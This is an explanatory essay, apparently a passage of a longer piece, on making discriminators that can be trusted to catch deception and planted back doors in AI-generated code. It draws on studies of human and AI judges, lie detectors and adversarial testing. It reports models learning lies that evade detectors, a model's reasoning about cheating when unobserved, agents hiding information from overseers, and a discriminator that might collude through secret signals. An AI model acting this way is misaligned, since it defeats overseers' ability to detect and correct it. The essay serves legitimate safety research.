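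Even when a model's answers pass for human, the reasoning behind them can look far from human. Carlsmith showed a transcript from OpenAI of a model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. It included repeated phrases such as "they parted illusions" and passages about whether anyone might be watching. He was unsure how to interpret this. A discriminator that receives only a model's finished answers has no access to such reasoning.

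Carlsmith said in the talk that nobody had yet seen an AI system conclude that its values were alien and that it should therefore take over, although some systems were plausibly almost capable of acting on such a conclusion. He counted the absence of such cases as evidence against the most pessimistic view, but warned that this could change within months.

None of these systems was trained against a discriminator to pass for a careful person, so they provide only indirect evidence about a system that was. To learn more, Carlsmith suggested training models in different ways, testing them in unfamiliar but harmless situations, and seeing how well researchers can predict what they do.

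## How a trusted discriminator might be produced

A discriminator that can recognise a well-hidden back door would probably be a large trained network, which people have no more reason to trust than the generator. People could train a second discriminator to test the first, but then something would have to test the second. This chain ends only with a check that people can trust without another trained judge, such as a calculation they can read, their own judgment, or a set of cases whose right answers they already know.

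Some proposals build on such a starting point in small steps. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses one in which a model learns to imitate a person who uses the model's previous version as an assistant. Whenever the trainers update what the model imitates, the assisted person also inspects the model for deception. This overseer is always at least as strong as what the model has learned to imitate, but the model may still become stronger than its overseer, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Even a weaker model could escape detection if hiding deception is easier than finding it. The inspections also have to be frequent, because a model that has already become deceptive may start to hide its deception.

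Small risks add up over such a chain. If the overseer has a 1 per cent chance of approving a deceptive model at each of 20 steps, the chance that it approves at least one is about 18 per cent. The approved model would then help to inspect its successor.

Other methods each serve some of the conditions for trust (competence, the right target, robustness and independence) better than the rest.

### Judges simple enough to read

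A linear classifier multiplies each of a few features by a weight and adds up the results. People can read the weights to check that it has the right target, and it is too simple to have aims of its own. Wiliński and colleagues could see from the weights of their 44-term discriminator that it rewarded length. But two of its features were scores from another language model, and nobody could inspect those scores in the same way.

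Simpler discriminators tend to be less competent. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) contains 557 pairs of text conversations. In each pair, one conversation was between two people and the other between a person and an AI system. A classifier that used only word frequencies identified the conversation between two people 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A small neural network was right 78 per cent of the time, although it also had the questioner's side of each conversation.

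A readable judge is not necessarily robust, because a generator can learn a simple rule from its rewards and then exploit it. Simple judges are most useful for faults that people can define in advance, such as a program opening a network connection it doesn't need.

### People as judges

People can judge outputs themselves, which ends the regress if they are competent. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, participants took it for the human in 73 per cent of games. They did so in 36 per cent of games when it had no such persona, and in 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

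The judges were therefore right only 27 per cent of the time against the persona. An exact imitation of the human participants would have fooled them half the time, so a generator trained on their judgments would get more reward for adopting the persona than for behaving like a real person.

The judges' methods were partly to blame. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, but were most accurate when they said something strange to see the reaction or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Mistaken beliefs about AI can also mislead judges. According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a leading model passed a Turing test in Finnish partly because it reproduced a cue that judges thought a language model couldn't produce.

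Speech is still easier to judge than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for human speakers.

Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee the ability to recognise machine-written text. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell machine-written advice from experts' advice. In another, university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of machine-written academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones.

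Experience working with machine-written text seems to help much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, recruited five people who often used language models for writing and editing. These five read 300 articles, half of them machine-written, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. In the first batch of articles, four people without this experience flagged 57 per cent of the machine-written ones as machine-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human-written ones. They were nearly as confident as the experienced readers.

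The five readers were more reliable as a group than individually. One experienced reader caught at least 87 per cent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17 per cent of those by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none when o1-Pro was told to sound more human. The majority verdict was still almost perfect because of the other four readers.

Each reader cost about $865, so getting a verdict from all five cost roughly $14 per article. At that price, scoring a million outputs during training would cost $14 million. The readers also judged only who wrote each article. Their most common clue was vocabulary such as "vibrant" and "crucial", which doesn't show whether the content is true, let alone whether a program is safe.

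AI judges can help people at much lower cost. On the conversations that Hager and colleagues collected, the original human judges were right 55 per cent of the time. Working from the transcripts, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89 per cent of the time.

Newer models do better still on longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. When a machine had rewritten or polished human work, leading models labelled the prose correctly only about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol cost less than 3 cents per document.

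These models also give reasons and quotations, which a person can check. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must predate language models because of a date in it. When it used this argument on texts in which a machine had written up human ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80 to 35 per cent. A person who knows this can discount the argument. But the researchers did not train generators against these judges, so the results are evidence that the judges are competent, but not that they would hold up against a generator trained to fool them.

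### Access to the generator's workings

An overseer might judge an output better with access to the process that produced it. William Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a small experiment to study this. An agent receives data, such as medical records, and tries to hide a sensitive fact, like each patient's sex, while changing the data as little as possible. The overseer receives the altered records and the sensitive fact for half of them, then tries to predict it for the other half. The agent's reward is higher when the overseer predicts badly.

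The agent's second objective is to hide the fact in the records so that its own decoding network can recover it. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that this network could read but the overseer could not. The network could then serve as an explanation, because the overseer could run it to measure how much the agent was hiding. In one version, the agent chooses how honest to be by setting how much random noise to add to the copy of the network it gives the overseer.

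Saunders presented a design but no results. In this design, the experimenters build the decoding network, so they know where it is. Real overseers would lack this advantage, because nobody knows whether such a code exists in an ordinary generator or which part of the network reads it.

A discriminator can also judge the generator's internal states. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing words is a crude way to compare meanings. For example, "Hi there" is closer to "Hit there" in wording, but much closer to "Good morning to you" in meaning. They therefore trained discriminators on the numbers in a language model's final layer, which represent meaning better than words do.

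Two discriminators learned to tell the internal states of the model in training from those of a fixed reference model processing the same answers. One specialised in answers people had preferred and the other in answers they had rejected. The model in training then learned to make its internal states harder to distinguish from the reference model's. Adding this to standard preference training consistently improved results on a chatbot benchmark and required modestly more computation.

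The "real" examples had to come from a model, because human samples have no final layer to compare. The method might therefore keep a generator close to a trusted model, but people would first need grounds for trusting that model.

Access to the generator's internal states can make a discriminator more competent, but training the generator against them could make the discriminator less robust. One participant in a forum discussion warned that the generator could move from faking its outputs to having thoughts that only look aligned. People would then lose internal states as a source of evidence. Developers could avoid this by leaving internal states out of the reward and using them only to check the finished generator.

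### Testing by adversaries

Before relying on a discriminator, developers can pay people to try to fool it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) with a classifier that filtered the output of a story-writing model. The model added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and the classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury.

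Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier would accept, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. The contractors later used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the verdict and suggested replacements. The researchers trained new versions of the classifier on these examples.

Contractors then took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier had become more robust, but the contractors could still defeat it. On ordinary story completions, the original and final versions each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so a normal test would not have revealed the improvement. The classifier's caution also led it to reject about a quarter of harmless examples.

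Later tests show that the result depends heavily on the attack. Russell and colleagues found that GPTZero caught all of GPT-4o's articles, even after paraphrasing. It caught 77 per cent of o1-Pro's articles, and 47 per cent when o1-Pro was told to sound human. In the conversations that Hager and colleagues used, giving the AI system a persona reduced Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent but had little effect on GPTZero. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59 per cent on ELIZA, which Opus identified every time.

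Adversarial testing also requires someone who knows the right answer. Contractors can easily tell whether a character in a story is hurt, but attackers know a back door is present only if they inserted it themselves. The test therefore covers only back doors that attackers can devise.

### Labelled cases of honesty and deception

Roko, who made the argument from perfect imitation, also proposed labelling examples by honesty instead of by source. Developers would collect tasks in which a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one. They would use some of these tasks to train the discriminator to detect deception. On others, the generator would receive the task score, minus a penalty if the discriminator detected cheating. Developers would introduce the tasks a few at a time and never reuse them, so the discriminator could not memorise the answers. They could keep a further set from both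 models to measure progress.

These labels train the discriminator to detect deception. But someone has to know which answers are deceptive, so the examples are limited to cases people can already judge.

Cundy and Gleave tested a similar idea with 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one that contradicted facts in the model's instructions. In one case, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened. They trained a linear lie detector on a language model's internal activity, using 5 per cent of the examples, and then used its verdicts to help label the rest for training.

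An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A lie earns less than the truth on average when the detector catches more than a third of lies. Even at the setting that allowed the fewest false alarms, the detector caught about 35 per cent of lies, so a model that lied at random should have done slightly better by telling the truth. Yet some models ended up giving deceptive answers more than 85 per cent of the time. This is probably because training favours the lies that the detector misses, and a model that tells only those lies earns close to 2 points each time.

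Training produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong enough. A method that trained the model on fixed pairs of answers, with little chance to try its own, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. Limiting exploration makes a model less likely to find lies the detector misses, but also less likely to find better answers. The detector relied partly on sentence structure, so training it on honesty labels had not taught it to detect dishonesty alone.

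### Competition between evaluator and agent

Paul Bricman proposed that an evaluator could become more accurate by competing with the agent it rates. People supply the first examples of what they want. The agent tries to earn high ratings, and the evaluator uses its attempts as an unlimited supply of negative examples. Human effort stays low because people don't have to label each attempt.

A critic objected that the initial examples may be consistent with many end points. If every initial example is an honest answer that also sounds convincing, the evaluator could learn to reward either honesty or convincingness and still fit the examples. The agent's attempts don't settle which one it learns, because the competition treats the agent's honest answers as negative examples along with its lies, so someone who knows which answers are honest has to label them.

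Bricman was not sure that competition would make the evaluator fully accurate about human preferences. He thought adversarial image generators gave mixed evidence, because competition makes their pictures much more realistic but still leaves artefacts. The experiments with co-trained discriminators likewise show that competition can keep a discriminator up to date, but they do not show that it gives the discriminator the right target.

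### Independence from the generator

Developers often build the discriminator from the same model as the generator. Damani and colleagues, for example, started both as separate copies of one model. This is convenient and keeps the two about equally strong, but both may miss a difference that the original model can't represent.

Language models may favour text like their own, which is one possible effect of shared origin. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers by other models from the same families. One family's answers may really be better or worse than another's, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7 per cent of its support, while the other judges gave them 42.1 per cent.

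All four families showed this effect, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent. A larger problem was that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55 per cent of comparisons.

Other evidence suggests that much apparent favouritism is really uncertainty. A model may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for the other model's answer too. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant once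 it was taken into account. Some models still showed a real bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a judge may be biased against its own outputs. Desai and colleagues found that recognising their own writing had little effect on models' scores when the task was to identify machine-written text.

In an adversarial scheme, a blind spot that the discriminator shares with the generator is probably a greater danger than self-preference. Training should correct a general preference for the generator's outputs, because the labels identify them, but it can't correct a shared blind spot as easily.

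Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to make them independent. The same persona reduced the accuracy of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to below 60 per cent, while GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns, resisted it. Developers can measure independence by testing two judges on the same known back doors and counting how many both miss.

### An acceptance test

Whichever methods developers use, they need to test the discriminator on cases with known answers. For a discriminator that looks for back doors in bug fixes, the test could have six steps:

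1. **Fix the scope.** State which kinds of program, generator and back door the test covers, and choose the score below which the discriminator rejects a program.
2. **Hold out generators.** Include programs from at least two generators that played no part in the discriminator's training.
3. **Plant failures.** Have people who did not build the discriminator put working back doors into 300 programs. Have them make harmless changes of similar size to 3,000 others, so that signs of editing don't reveal the answer.
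4. **Count the errors.** Record both missed back doors and false alarms.
5. **Change what shouldn't matter.** Alter layout and variable names, then check that the verdicts stay the same. Desai and colleagues did something similar by changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Three leading models changed at most four verdicts each on who wrote the prose, and likewise on who had the ideas, no more than when they judged the same documents twice.
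6. **Repeat after training.** Train the generator against the discriminator, then run the test again with new planted cases, including some from attackers who have studied the discriminator.

If the discriminator misses a fraction m of back doors, the chance that it catches all 300 planted ones is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent when m is 1 per cent, so a perfect result puts the miss rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would require the discriminator to catch all of about 3,000 planted back doors.

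Developers also have to count failed attempts. A discriminator that misses 1 per cent of back doors still has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If developers test 20 such discriminators, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

The number of back doors that get through depends on both the miss rate and how often back doors occur. If one program in 1,000 contains a back door, a million programs contain 1,000, and a discriminator that misses 1 per cent of them lets about 10 through. If it also rejects a quarter of safe programs, as the story classifier did with harmless examples, people will have to review about 250,000 false alarms.

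All these figures assume that real back doors resemble the planted ones. Planters can use only the tricks they know, and they may rarely use one that fools the discriminator. Suppose the discriminator always misses one type of back door, and this type makes up 0.5 per cent of those planters write. There is a 22 per cent chance that none of the 300 planted cases is of this type, in which case the discriminator could get a perfect score. A generator trained to pass the discriminator's checks might then use this type every time, and all its back doors would get through.

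Repeating the test after training helps if the people planting back doors can learn new tricks from the generator's latest programs, but they may overlook a trick for the same reason the discriminator does. The test also can't rule out that the discriminator has aims of its own. Such a discriminator could catch every planted back door and still approve one that carried a secret signal from the generator. Ruling this out requires evidence from how the discriminator was built or from inspecting its workings.
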